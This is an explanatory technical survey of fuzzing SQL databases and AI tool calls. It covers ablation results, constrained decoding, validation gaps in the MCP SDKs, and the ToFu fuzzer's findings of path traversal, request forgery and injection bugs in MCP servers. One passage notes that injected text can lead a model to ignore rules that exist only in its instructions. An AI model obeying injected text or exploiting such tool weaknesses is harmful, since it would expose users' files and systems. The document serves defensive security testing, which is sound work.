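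A comparison between whole fuzzers can't show which of Squirrel's parts made the difference. For that, Zhong and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed. They tested these versions on SQLite:

| Version | First crash | Distinct crashes in 24 hours | Bugs with hourly patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Squirrel | 4 minutes | About 600 | 9 |
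| AFL's byte mutations, with coverage feedback | 32 minutes | 30 | 1 |
| Valid syntax and coverage feedback, but no semantic filling of names | 261 minutes | 10 | 1 |
| Valid syntax and semantic filling, but no coverage feedback | 700 minutes | 3 | 1 |

They couldn't test semantic filling without valid syntax, because Squirrel needs a query that parses before it can work out which names belong where.

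Surprisingly, valid syntax alone did worse than AFL. Zhong and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed. The AFL-equivalent version ran 507 queries a second, while the version with valid syntax and no semantic filling ran 220. This fits the branch counts, since a query that parses but refers to the wrong names doesn't get much further into SQLite than one that fails to parse. Valid syntax alone therefore brought only a small gain per query while cutting speed by more than half.

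Removing coverage feedback worsened results the most on every measure except the bug count, probably because feedback lets the fuzzer build on partial progress. Squirrel reached the old SQLite bug described in the previous section in less than 14 minutes through a series of small changes. A coverage-guided fuzzer can keep the result of each change as the starting point for the next. Without feedback, it has no basis for keeping one valid query over another.

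Results on MySQL support this explanation. On average, the version without feedback produced about the same share of valid queries as the complete Squirrel but reached far less of the code. Its five runs varied widely, with more than 40% of queries valid in two runs and less than 10% in the other three. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MySQL's small seeds led this version to keep producing simple, repetitive queries.

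They conclude that feedback matters most, but the crash counts exaggerate its lead because 600 crashes came from two bugs. With hourly patching, the three reduced versions each found one bug. The experiment gives good evidence that the parts work much better together than separately, but only weak evidence for ranking them.

Coverage feedback can also favor invalid queries. Early in a run, queries with syntax errors reach a lot of error-handling code for the first time, so the fuzzer treats them as interesting and spends time mutating them instead of the valid seeds. Zhong and colleagues noticed this in Squirrel and suggested ignoring new branches in very short executions. SQLBull's rule that a query must pass all the database's checks before it can become a seed also addresses the problem.

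### Feedback in later fuzzers

According to Gao and colleagues, Squirrel was the first crash-finding database fuzzer to use feedback from execution. ParserFuzz, SQLBull and FuzzySQL also use it. FuzzySQL (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is built around a language model. It expands the database's grammar into templates, which the model turns into complete statements that suit the current tables. The fuzzer then combines and alters test cases that reach new code, and tries to repair promising test cases that fail.

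All of these fuzzers found many bugs:

| Fuzzer | Bugs found | Databases with bugs | Tested without coverage feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 63 | SQLite, MySQL, MariaDB | Yes |
| ParserFuzz | 81 | SQLite, MySQL, MariaDB, CockroachDB, TiDB | Yes |
| SQLBull | 63 | MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL, CockroachDB, DuckDB | No |
| FuzzySQL | 64 | SQLite, MySQL, MariaDB, ClickHouse | No |

The totals aren't a ranking, because the teams tested different versions for different lengths of time. Liang and Hu, for example, ran ParserFuzz on MySQL for three months but on MariaDB for three weeks.

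ParserFuzz's ablation is the best evidence on feedback after Squirrel's. In 24-hour runs on five databases, the complete ParserFuzz found 19 bugs, and a version that ignored coverage found 6. On CockroachDB, the complete version found 6 and the second version found none. The second version stopped both saving queries and rewarding grammar rules, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

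Both versions used the same grammar, and feedback only slightly increased the number of grammar edges exercised (links from one grammar rule to another that can follow it). Liang and Hu therefore argue that feedback mainly helps ParserFuzz combine features in new ways. A random generator can produce an unusual index in one query and an unusual sort order in another, but it can't detect that both are worth building on.

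### When more valid queries don't help

AFL produced 2.2 times as many correct inputs for PostgreSQL as Squirrel did because it ran many more inputs, but Squirrel reached 4.4 times as many new edges. Zhong and colleagues point out that a fuzzer that ran the same correct query forever would have perfect validity but never reach new code. A valid query gets past the first two stages of the database, but it still has to do something new in the later stages.

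Liang and Liu found the same pattern when they compared SQLBull with other tools in 24-hour runs, repeated ten times. Fewer than 1% of AFL's queries were correct, and it found no bugs. Two versions of SQLancer produced close to 99.9% correct queries but reached less code and found fewer bugs than SQLBull. The comparison is a little unfair to SQLancer, whose main purpose is to detect wrong results. Its handwritten templates produce queries that suit those checks, which limits the variety of the queries.

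The comparison between SQLBull and Squirrel on MySQL is more informative. About 42% of each fuzzer's queries were correct, yet Squirrel reached only 59% as much code as SQLBull. Since validity was about the same, the gap probably comes from the content of the queries. Nearly 70% of SQLBull's queries contained a subquery, compared with 19% of Squirrel's, and 34% contained a conditional expression, compared with 6%. Liang and Liu used Squirrel's default seeds and acknowledge that it might do better with a more varied set.

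SQLBull's advantage also depends on where it starts in the grammar. When Liang and Liu directed it away from SQL expressions and towards arbitrary other features, its coverage on MySQL fell by about 13%, though it still found an average of two bugs per run.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between validity and coverage when they tried different language models in FuzzySQL. Over 12 hours on MySQL, the small model Gemma2-9B produced the most valid statements, but Qwen3-30B reached the most new edges.

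With a strict validity filter, FuzzySQL would also have missed some bugs. Sixteen of its bugs came from test cases that were initially invalid. In one of these cases, an SQLite query used the same table twice without aliases, so SQLite rejected a column reference as ambiguous. FuzzySQL passed the error message to the language model, which added an alias to one use of the table. The repaired query then made SQLite read or write outside a block of memory.

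FuzzySQL discards statements that fail because an object already exists or the database lacks a feature, as well as very short statements with syntax errors. It repairs common, predictable errors with fixed rules and sends the rest to the model. Most of this work involves semantic errors. In 12 hours of grammar-guided generation on MySQL, Chen and colleagues collected 65,591 errors, and less than a third of them concerned syntax.

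The FuzzySQL paper measures the value of repair by running reduced versions of the fuzzer on MySQL for 24 hours. The complete fuzzer found six bugs, the version without repair found four, and the version without repair or mutation found one. The time to the first bug rose from 50 minutes to two hours and then to three and a half. Both reduced versions still reached more than 95% as many edges as the complete one. Six bugs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a small difference in coverage can accompany a large difference in bugs found.

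Some crashes even depend on input that breaks a rule. Liang and Hu describe a one-line TiDB statement that restores a deleted table using the number of an earlier job. Job numbers are never zero, but a statement with a zero is still syntactically valid because TiDB's parser doesn't check for it. Given a zero, TiDB acts as if the user had supplied a table name, tries to use the missing name, and crashes. A fuzzer that used only the numbers of real jobs would never find this bug.

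### Could a better generator replace feedback?

Coverage guidance is useful partly because good generators are hard to write. A person who knows a program well can write a generator that produces complex, valid inputs every time, but this takes a lot of work, and the generator usually suits only that program. If an AI coding agent can write such generators easily, a fuzzer may no longer need to mutate inputs or track coverage. Vikram and Padhye (2026) tested this in *Fuzzing with Agents?*.

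An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 received the source code of a Java library and access to a terminal. It had up to an hour to write a generator, try it in two-minute fuzzing sessions, look at the resulting inputs and improve the generator. In two of the three configurations, the agent also received a report on important branches that its inputs rarely took. A finished generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average.

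The targets were seven Java libraries, including a JSON parser, a BZip2 compression tool and a JavaScript compiler. Vikram and Padhye ran each agent-written generator for three hours with coverage guidance and three hours without it, and did the same with generators that people had written for earlier research. Without guidance, the generator made new random choices each time. The coverage-guided fuzzer recorded the random bytes behind those choices, mutated them and kept the ones that reached code that had not yet run.

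With the agent-written generators, guidance changed coverage by an average of −0.1%, +0.8% or +2.0%, depending on the configuration, and none of the differences was statistically significant on any library. With the human-written generators, guidance increased coverage by an average of 40%, and the gains were significant on all seven libraries.

Much of that 40% comes from one library, BZip2. Its human-written generator produced purely random bytes, and guidance increased its coverage by 229%. Without BZip2, the average gain is about 8.5%. The agent's generator wrote BZip2's headers, checksums and compression tables correctly from the start, so guidance could add little coverage.

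The agents usually wrote good generators. On four of the seven libraries, at least one configuration reached significantly more code than the human-written generator. They clearly failed on BCEL, a library that reads compiled Java programs, where all three configurations reached 54% less code. The human-written generator used BCEL's own functions to build valid programs. The agents had access to the same functions but wrote raw bytes instead, and BCEL's parser often rejected the result.

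Vikram and Padhye conclude that effort may be better spent on generators than on cleverer mutation. Their results reasonably support this, but they measured only coverage. In FuzzySQL's ablation, the number of bugs found fell from six to one while coverage fell by less than 5%, so a 2% gain in coverage from guidance might matter more than it appears to.

Their mutation is also cruder than Squirrel's. Changing one byte that controls an early choice can restructure the entire input, which makes it difficult to build on an earlier success. Squirrel can replace a single clause and leave the rest of the query's structure unchanged. Guidance might therefore add more to an agent-written SQL generator if the fuzzer mutated its queries this way.

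The agents also had feedback. They ran their generators, studied the results and rewrote the code, and two configurations gave them detailed coverage reports. In those configurations, coverage rose above that of the first attempt in 74% of runs. The agents without the reports ended up with similar coverage, but they too could see the fuzzer's statistics. Feedback may still have done much of what it does in Squirrel, but while the agent was writing the generator.

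The closest existing test for databases involves SQLancer, which Vikram and Padhye mention as an example of a generator strong enough to need neither coverage guidance nor mutation. In Liang and Liu's experiments, SQLBull found more bugs than two versions of SQLancer, one of which used the database's query plans as feedback. But SQLancer relies on fixed templates, while an agent can read a database's source code and write a generator for its features. A direct test would have an agent write an SQL generator, then compare how many bugs the generator finds with and without coverage guidance. A newer model than Opus 4.5 would probably write a better generator, which would be harder for coverage guidance to improve.

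## How formal is a tool call compared with an SQL query?

A tool call looks about as formal as an SQL query, but software checks much less of its meaning. A database engine checks the grammar and the names in a query before executing it. The model's provider, the server and the tool's own code may each check part of a tool call, but some rules are never checked.

| Layer | Example of a rule | What checks it | SQL counterpart |
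|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol message | A call must name a tool | Library code on the server | The protocol that carries queries from client to database |
| Schema | Units must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit" | The server, and sometimes the provider while the model writes | SQL's grammar |
| Rules linking fields | The return flight must leave after the outbound one | The tool's code, if its developer wrote a check | A selected column must belong to a table in the FROM clause |
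| Language inside a string | A URL needs a host | Whatever program receives the string | A text constant, which the database mostly just stores |
| Description | The file should be in the project folder | Nothing, unless the tool's code repeats the rule | Comments and documentation |
| Session state | The basket must exist | The tool's code or the protocol library | The engine's own record of which tables exist |

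### One call, two schemas

The library code on an MCP server checks each incoming message against the protocol's schema, which is very loose about tool calls. Sun and colleagues show that this schema requires a tool name, which must be a string, and allows an "arguments" object that can contain anything. A weather call with the units set to "kelvin" is therefore a valid MCP message, even though it violates the tool's own schema.

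A tool's schema serves the same purpose as SQL's grammar. It comes with the tool, so a fuzzer doesn't need a translator like the one that makes up most of Squirrel's code. The schema also describes a much smaller language, which is partly why it is easy to keep a tool call syntactically valid. Squirrel can add an ORDER BY clause or a nested query to almost any SELECT statement, but a call to a weather tool has no place for either.

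### Rules that the schema leaves out

A schema mostly describes fields one at a time. OpenAI gives the example of a light-switching tool with two true-or-false arguments, "on" and "off". Each value is valid by itself, but a call that sets both to true makes no sense. OpenAI advises developers to choose a structure that can't represent such a call. Here, a single field that accepts "on" or "off" would be enough.

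Other links between fields are harder to remove. JSON Schema, the language that tool schemas use, has no standard keyword for comparing two values, so it can't require a return date to fall after a departure date. The tool's code has to check that, and the rule is useful only for that tool. SQL also has many such rules, but the engine enforces them and they are the same for every query, which is why Squirrel could reuse most of its relation rules across databases.

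Strings are a bigger problem. Ananto and colleagues point out that two arguments can both have the type "string" even though one holds an SQL query and the other a URL. The query must be valid SQL and refer to tables that exist, while the URL must include a host, and the tool's developer may want to allow only certain hosts. A database rejects a malformed query, and a networking library will usually reject a malformed URL, but neither the library nor the schema checks whether a well-formed URL leads to the right place.

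File paths have even less grammar, and the body of an email has none. Almost any string is a legal path, and the rule that matters is usually that the path must stay inside a permitted folder.

So a tool that accepts SQL takes a very formal language in a field whose schema is just "string". A fuzzer that used only the schema would mostly produce syntax errors, as AFL did. Everything in the previous two sections about mutating SQL applies directly to that one argument.

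Developers can restrict the contents of a string somewhat. A schema can require a standard format, such as a date or an email address, or a match to a given pattern. OpenAI also offers custom tools, which take plain text instead of JSON. The developer can supply a grammar for that text, written as a regular expression or in a version of Lark, a notation for grammars. One of OpenAI's examples requires a timestamp with a month, day, year and time, but it accepts any day of one or two digits, so "February 99 2025 at 10AM" would pass. In principle a developer could supply a grammar for SQL, but OpenAI warns that its API may reject a grammar that is too complex, and no such grammar would contain the names of existing tables.

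The tool's description often contains rules that the schema lacks. Ananto and colleagues give the example of a path argument whose type is "string" and whose description calls it a file within the workspace. The model reads this description and will probably follow it, but nothing enforces it unless the tool's code does. They also report that descriptions and code often disagree, so a tester can't rely on the description as a specification either.

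Finally, a call can be correct in every field and still be wrong when it arrives. The shopping basket is one example, and MCP itself has others. An MCP server can ask the user for information with a form or by sending the user to a web page, but it must use only the methods the client has announced it supports. Sun and colleagues note that checking the request alone can't detect a violation, because whether the request is allowed depends on what the client announced earlier. They studied the November 2025 revision of MCP, which still had sessions.

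### How constrained decoding works

Strict mode, which keeps a model's calls within the schema, relies on a technique called constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding changes this as follows:

1. The provider compiles the schema into a grammar before the model starts writing.
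2. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete output that fits the grammar.
3. It masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and picks a token.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) illustrates token masking with a tiny grammar for sums of the digits 0 and 1. After "0+", the next token must be a digit, so the software masks a second plus sign.

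Masked output fits the grammar, but it may not be the valid answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Suppose a ticket tool accepts the types "standard" and "express", and a user asks for a standby ticket. The model gives a 90% probability to the token "stand" and 10% to "express". After "stand", it gives 99% to "by" and 1% to "ard", so "standard" has a total probability of only 0.9%. If the model wrote without a mask and the software discarded every invalid answer, about 92% of the remaining answers would be "express". With masking, the model writes "standard" 90% of the time, because "stand" is legal at the first step and the mask then forces "ard".

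Generation with masking can also fail to finish. Parys and colleagues mention models that keep opening brackets, which is legal at every step but never produces a complete output.

Throwing away invalid answers avoids the distortion but wastes a lot of computation. Parys and colleagues reduce the waste by recording every dead end that can be identified from the grammar during generation, so that later attempts avoid them all. Their tests included generating test scripts for SQLite. In some of their fuzzing experiments, an older method that records only the failures it encounters still rejected over 99% of samples after 1,000 attempts, while their method rejected between 70% and 95% after 100. Their method also produced seeds that reached more code than those from approximate methods, presumably because the seeds were more varied. These rejection rates come from models with 7 to 70 billion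 parameters and complicated grammars, so they are a poor guide to how often a leading model gets a weather call wrong.

### What strict schemas guarantee

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that guarantees the JSON in a tool call will fit a particular schema. The earlier JSON mode made models more reliable at producing JSON that parses, but it didn't guarantee that the JSON would fit a schema. Google has a similar feature for its Gemini models, and its *Structured output* page lists generating inputs for tools among the feature's uses.

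Anthropic illustrates the difference with a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might write "two" or put the digit 2 in quotation marks, and either could break the tool. With strict mode, it writes the number 2. Anthropic also guarantees that the tool's name will be one of those provided to the model.

The guarantee has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and an output that reaches its length limit may be incomplete. A value from a fixed list can also come back with different capitalisation, without an error. A tool that compares such values exactly could reject a call that the provider treated as valid. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* has the same exceptions for refusals and length limits.

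Providers also support only part of JSON Schema, and not the same part:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Patterns for strings | Simple ones | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Optional fields | Up to 24 per request | None, though a field can accept an empty value |
| Size | Up to 20 strict tools per request | Up to 5,000 properties and 10 levels of nesting per schema |
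| Default for tool calls | Off | Depends on the API |

The limits exist because the grammar can grow very quickly. Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of it. Because ranges are not supported, the schema for a flight search in one of Anthropic's own examples lists every allowed number of passengers from 1 to 10. Listing every allowed value would not work for a price.

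Strict mode isn't always on, either. OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, tries to convert each tool's schema to strict form and falls back to best effort if it can't. The older Chat Completions interface uses best effort unless the developer turns on strict mode.

Even a perfect grammar only constrains the form of a tool call. OpenAI describes how a model using custom tools can write very long or repetitive text that follows the grammar but means the wrong thing. A loose grammar makes this problem worse. *Structural Tag Usage*, part of the documentation for the constrained-decoding engine XGrammar, warns that if one part of a grammar can match almost anything, the constraints after it can become ineffective.

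Neither Anthropic's documentation nor OpenAI's gives a rate of invalid calls without strict mode, though Anthropic's lists wrong types and missing fields as typical errors. Broken JSON should be rare with OpenAI's models, since JSON mode is always on for tool calls. With strict mode on, schema errors should also be rare, apart from the exceptions above. To get a figure comparable to Squirrel's share of valid queries, one would also have to count as invalid the calls that fit the schema but name a basket that doesn't exist or an impossible date.

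### What the official software kits don't check

Strict mode restricts only the model. A fuzzer, or any other program that connects to a server directly, can send anything, so the server still has to check what arrives. Many developers leave the protocol-level checks to MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), libraries for building clients and servers in a particular programming language. If an SDK omits a check, every server built on it lacks that check unless the developer adds it.

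Sun and colleagues built MCPGuard to find these omissions. They compared the Python and TypeScript kits, the two with the most downloads, with the MCP specification. The specification has a machine-readable schema and a set of prose documents, and MCPGuard handles them separately:

- **Schema:** It extracts each constraint, such as a required field or a range of numbers, and looks for the same constraint in the kit's definition of that field. This is an exact comparison and needs no language model.
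- **Prose:** It collects sentences with words such as MUST, searches the kit for functions that seem relevant, and asks GPT-5.5 three times whether the code lacks the required check. It keeps the cases where a majority of the answers report a violation.

The range check shows how the first method works. When an MCP server asks the client's model to write something, the request can include a number called costPriority, which the schema limits to between 0 and 1. MCPGuard found that the Python kit defined this field as an optional decimal number with no minimum or maximum. It then tested the value 1001.0, and the kit accepted it. Because the value had the right type, the kit would not have warned a developer who relied on the limit. The TypeScript kit does enforce the limit.

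Every candidate goes through a final stage in which MCPGuard tries to confirm it, by running the kit on a bad input or by examining more of the surrounding code. These are the gaps that survived:

| Missing check | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Required field | 1 | 2 |
| Numeric range | 3 | 0 |
| Format of a web address or similar identifier | 5 | 14 |
| Byte encoding | 2 | 0 |
| Rules stated in prose | 2 | 3 |
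| Total | 13 | 19 |

Seven of the gaps are common to both kits. The kits' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings.

The final stage mattered much more for the prose rules, since it confirmed only 5 of the 39 candidates from the language model, compared with 27 of the 44 from the schema comparison. In one rejected case, the function given to GPT-5.5 did not check for requests that arrive too early, but an outer layer of the kit did. Formal rules are easier to test partly because a tester can tell exactly which input should fail.

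MCP's official conformance suite had detected none of this. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks, as well as every required check in an independent suite. Those suites run a complete server and mostly send it valid messages, so they would detect a missing range check only if they sent a number outside the range. Even then, a test client built with the same kit might block the bad value before sending it. However, the suites test some things that MCPGuard doesn't, such as whether a server responds properly over a network.

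Sun and colleagues tested whether real servers have the gaps by sending harmless malformed values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. They used a plain web client instead of a kit. All 32 servers accepted a malformed website address and a malformed icon address in the opening handshake.

Servers responded differently to a malformed identifier in a request to read a resource. Eleven didn't offer the operation. Of the other 21, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked it up and reported that they couldn't find it, and one accepted it. Many developers therefore seem to add checks where a bad value would matter. The unanimous result is for descriptive fields that a server may never use, and accepting bad values in them does no obvious harm. MCPGuard also tests only the protocol's own fields, so its results don't show how often servers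 fail to check a tool's arguments against the tool's schema.

### Typed models of agent protocols

Like Squirrel's developers, some researchers who study agent protocols have built intermediate representations, but they use them to look for missing or broken rules, not to mutate tool calls.

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) translates all ten official MCP kits into a common representation that records each function a kit can call and the conditions for each call. This suits the specification because most of its clauses have the form "if this happens, send that". For example, a server should tell its clients when its list of tools changes, if it has announced that it supports such notices. The TypeScript kit does this, but the Python kit didn't. The method uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find the part of a kit relevant to a clause, and then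 uses a language model to judge whether that part implements the clause. About 86% of the omissions it reported were real.

Yang, Bai and Lu also classified the 275 clauses in a 2025 version of the specification by how strict they are. Only 59 (21.5%) are unconditional requirements. Another 78 apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a server uses HTTP, and the remaining 138 are recommendations or options. An MCP kit that doesn't implement a clause therefore doesn't necessarily have a bug, and two kits that treat the same message differently may both comply with the specification. SQL dialects differ too, but each database engine defines what is valid for its own users.

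In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) model whole conversations instead of code. They extract clauses from a protocol's documents and turn each permitted step into a record of who acts, what triggers the step, what must already be true and what changes. The record also shows whether the step belongs to the protocol, to its surroundings (an expiring password, say) or to an attacker. They compile these records into TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. A model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a security rule, such as the rule that an agent can't pass on more powers than it had. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there, and an adapter can replay them against a real SDK.

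Zheng and Zhang report 33 violations across five protocols and 11 security principles. But they wrote the principles themselves, and some of the violations don't break any guarantee in the protocol. They label each finding to show whether it does. Their results are preliminary, and they are withholding details until the affected developers have had time to respond. Their models have only two or three agents each, so a rule that holds in a model could still fail in a larger system.

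People also had to interpret the documents by hand, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Zheng and Zhang extracted 37 clauses from MCP's specification; Yang, Bai and Lu counted 275; and Sun and colleagues collected 485 rules from the prose alone. Some of the difference comes from which versions the teams used and what they counted as a rule. A tester who reads a database's grammar file doesn't have this problem, because the file lists its rules one by one.

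## What has been found by sending mutated, schema-valid calls straight to tools?

ToFu, a fuzzer that Ananto and colleagues published in October 2026, found 253 bugs in 118 MCP servers by calling their tools directly with hostile arguments, without a model. ToFu didn't need a crash to detect any of them. It is a close counterpart to a database fuzzer because it uses edge coverage as a guide, as Squirrel does, and builds its calls from each tool's schema. The experiments don't isolate either feature, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

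### Earlier work on web APIs

Testers of web APIs faced much the same problem years earlier. A web API lets one program use another over the internet by sending it requests, such as to create or delete a blog post. Many services publish a machine-readable list of the requests they accept, often in a format called OpenAPI (formerly Swagger). Like a tool's schema, the list gives the fields of each request and their types.

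Some requests need a value that only the service can supply. On a blog, one request creates a post and returns its identifier, and the requests that read, change or delete the post must include that identifier. Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk (2018), in *REST-ler*, introduced a fuzzer, now usually spelled RESTler, that works out these dependencies from the service's description:

1. It notes which requests return each kind of object and which requests need one.
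2. It takes a sequence of requests that worked and adds another request, but only if the earlier responses provide everything the new one needs.
3. It fills in the remaining values from a small dictionary, which might contain 0, 1 and an empty string.
4. It runs the sequence and passes on the identifiers that the service returns. If the last response reports success, it keeps the sequence and tries to extend it further. Otherwise it drops the sequence.

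This does the same job as when Squirrel fills in table names, except that RESTler must first get the name from a response.

Atlidakis and colleagues tested RESTler on a small blog service in which they had planted a bug that appears only if a request to change a post includes a checksum the service returned earlier. A version of RESTler that ignored dependencies covered up to 130 lines of the service's code and never found the bug. A version that tracked dependencies but ignored the responses covered about 150 lines and found it, but needed more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. The complete RESTler covered as much with fewer than 800 tests in 179 seconds. The blog service had only 189 lines of code, but longer sequences of requests also reached more code in GitLab, a large application for hosting software projects. In the part of GitLab that handles commits, the number of lines covered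 beyond those run at startup rose from 498 with one request to 1,453 with three.

RESTler uses response status codes as feedback, not code coverage. Its only oracle is the status code for an internal server error, so it can't detect a request that succeeds and returns somebody else's data. It also finds dependencies with simple heuristics, which *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022) criticises as inaccurate, so a tester can miss real dependencies and act on false ones.

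Schemathesis takes more of its oracle from the service's description. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) explains how it converts a JSON Schema into a generator of valid values. The conversion should carry over to tools, whose schemas are also written in JSON Schema. Schemathesis can also alter a schema slightly to generate requests that the service ought to reject. It then checks whether each response's status code, format and contents match the description.

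Schemathesis reported 755 bugs in 16 open-source services, and only 111 of them were internal server errors. RESTler's oracle would have missed the rest, though developers could fix some of them by correcting the API description instead of the code. Schemathesis can also run with Atheris, the coverage-guided Python fuzzer on which Ananto and colleagues later built ToFu. But Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo wrote in 2021 that measuring what coverage feedback adds for web APIs had so far been impractical.

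### Leaving the model out

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends testing the validation of tool calls independently of the model by sending crafted calls straight to the layer that controls access. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions offers no protection at that layer, and injected text may cause the model to ignore it.

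Checking a call against the schema doesn't show who determined its content. MCP doesn't show this either, since it standardises the format of a call but, as *VIPER-MCP* (2026) points out, doesn't enforce semantic preconditions.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, partly by sending them calls from a fixed collection of hostile inputs. The testing revealed 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and path traversal, in which a caller reaches files outside the permitted folder. But an outside tester has to infer what happened. In one case, the main evidence that a server had contacted an internal address was a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Slow responses can have other causes, although Padilla reviewed the stronger signals by hand. Such results are also hard to repeat, because 193 of the 464 servers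 in one scan had disappeared three days later.

Ananto and colleagues instead ran open-source servers on their own machine, where they could instrument the code and call each tool thousands of times.

### How ToFu makes its calls

ToFu handles one tool at a time:

1. It reads the tool's name, description and schema, and converts them to a standard form.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads this information and chooses which of ToFu's failure checks apply to the tool.
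3. The model then writes seeds aimed at those checks, about 11 per tool on average. It adapts hostile values from a prepared collection to the tool's fields. If the tool takes a document, it can call small programs that build a valid PDF or spreadsheet.
4. Atheris mutates the seeds as strings of bytes. A decoder turns each string into a set of arguments, and the harness calls the tool with them.
5. If a call reaches new edges, Atheris keeps its bytes for further mutation. ToFu also applies the failure checks to every call.

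The model isn't used after step 3, so fuzzing requires no model calls and the model's randomness can't affect the coverage signal.

For the weather tool in the first section, the decoder would build the location from the mutated bytes and take the units from the two listed values, so mutation alone should never produce "kelvin". The decoder handles nested objects and lists the same way, one level at a time. However, ToFu's seeds deliberately break the schema by including a few values of the wrong type, to test how the tool reacts.

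The decoding idea comes from *Semantic Fuzzing with Zest* (2018), and the coverage-guided runs by Vikram and Padhye also used it. Every byte string decodes to some valid input, so a fuzzer with no XML-specific logic can mutate an XML document.

Atheris changes a byte without any information about what that byte controls, whereas Squirrel's mutator works on labelled parts of a query. This makes ToFu much easier to extend to a new tool, because nobody has to write a translator or a mutator. However, one changed byte can restructure the whole input, which Vikram and Padhye call the havoc effect. *BeDivFuzz* (2022) reduces the problem by keeping one string for choices about structure and another for values, much as Squirrel separates a query's skeleton from its data.

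The havoc effect probably matters less for tool calls than for SQL, since most calls have only a few fields and little structure for a mutation to destroy. String values such as SQL queries and web addresses are the difficult part, because the decoder has no grammar for them.

### How ToFu recognises a failure

ToFu has 74 failure checks, most of them based on CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They fall into these groups:

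| Evidence | Checks | Languages | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations that the tool performs | 32 | Python | The tool opens a file outside its permitted folder |
| The argument, together with whether the tool accepted it | 22 | Python and JavaScript | The tool accepts an internal network address that it should refuse |
| The response, error text, running time and anything left behind | 20 | Mostly both | The tool leaves a temporary file behind |

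ToFu observes operations with 21 tracers, which are hooks on the Python functions through which a tool reaches a sink (an operation such as opening a file, running a command or contacting a server). For example, if a file tool should stay inside one folder, the tracer records every path the tool opens. The check converts both the path and the folder to their full forms, following any links, and reports a failure if the file is outside the folder. Because the check uses the file that the tool opened, it works however the argument disguised the path.

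The tracers run inside the target program and exist only for Python. For JavaScript servers, ToFu relies mostly on outcome rules, which the model writes when it chooses the checks. When an input fails a check, the rule gives one of these instructions:

- The tool must reject the input, so any successful return is a failure.
- The tool may return normally, but only with a harmless value from a list, such as an empty list.
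- The tool is supposed to accept such inputs, so ToFu reports nothing.

An outcome rule applies only if the call returns without an error, since an error means that the tool has already rejected the input.

A fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have missed one of the bugs. A JavaScript tool takes screenshots of web pages. When given the address of a file on the server's own disk, it returned an image of the file and reported success. The address was well formed and fitted the schema. Only the word "webpage" in the tool's description indicated that the call should have failed. From that description, the model had written a rule that the tool must reject such addresses, so ToFu reported the call.

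The language model doesn't judge individual calls, but it influences the verdict by choosing checks and writing rules, and its choices depend on the description. It selected an average of three checks per tool, though others run automatically. When Ananto and colleagues instead ran all 74 checks on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled. On tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false.

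The same experiment found 13 real bugs that ToFu's normal selection had missed. Five were in one JavaScript server, for which the model had picked a check that needs a Python tracer. A simple rule matching checks to the server's language would fix that, and a model newer than GPT-4.1 might not make the mistake.

### What it found

ToFu reported 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. Ananto and colleagues reproduced the failures, read the code and considered what each server was for, so that they wouldn't count a script runner for running scripts. They rejected 103 candidates as harmless and merged 152 duplicates. This left 253 bugs, which affect 343 tools:

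| Weakness | Bugs | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns part of its input without neutralising markup |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes a file outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Copies line breaks into a log, so a caller can forge entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts an internal address for the caller |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends out its contents |
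| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of an argument as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to clean up after a call |

More than two-thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection. Reflected markup leads to cross-site scripting only if a browser renders the output, and Ananto and colleagues count log injection as low impact if the log holds only debugging output. The 79 bugs that involve files, internal addresses, stolen data or commands are more worrying.

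The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 in the main comparison, but that comparison includes only servers that gave a successful response to at least one hostile input, so it leaves out any server that correctly rejected them all. ToFu ran calls on 417 servers in all, and 118 is 28% of those. That share may be too low, because some of the servers need logins or outside services that Ananto and colleagues didn't have, and ToFu would have missed any bugs behind them. The tool count also needs qualifying, since 3,405 tools were extracted from the code of the 273 servers, but ToFu executed about 1,500 in each of three repeated runs.

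Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on the 273 servers. CodeQL searches source code for risky patterns. Cisco's MCP Scanner looks for threats in tool descriptions and compares those descriptions with the code. ToolFuzz has an agent carry out generated requests and looks for errors. VIPER-MCP traces arguments to sinks and then has an agent try to confirm the result. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 5, simply reviewed each tool.

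| Analyser | Servers flagged | Of these, also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|
| ToFu | 118 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 |
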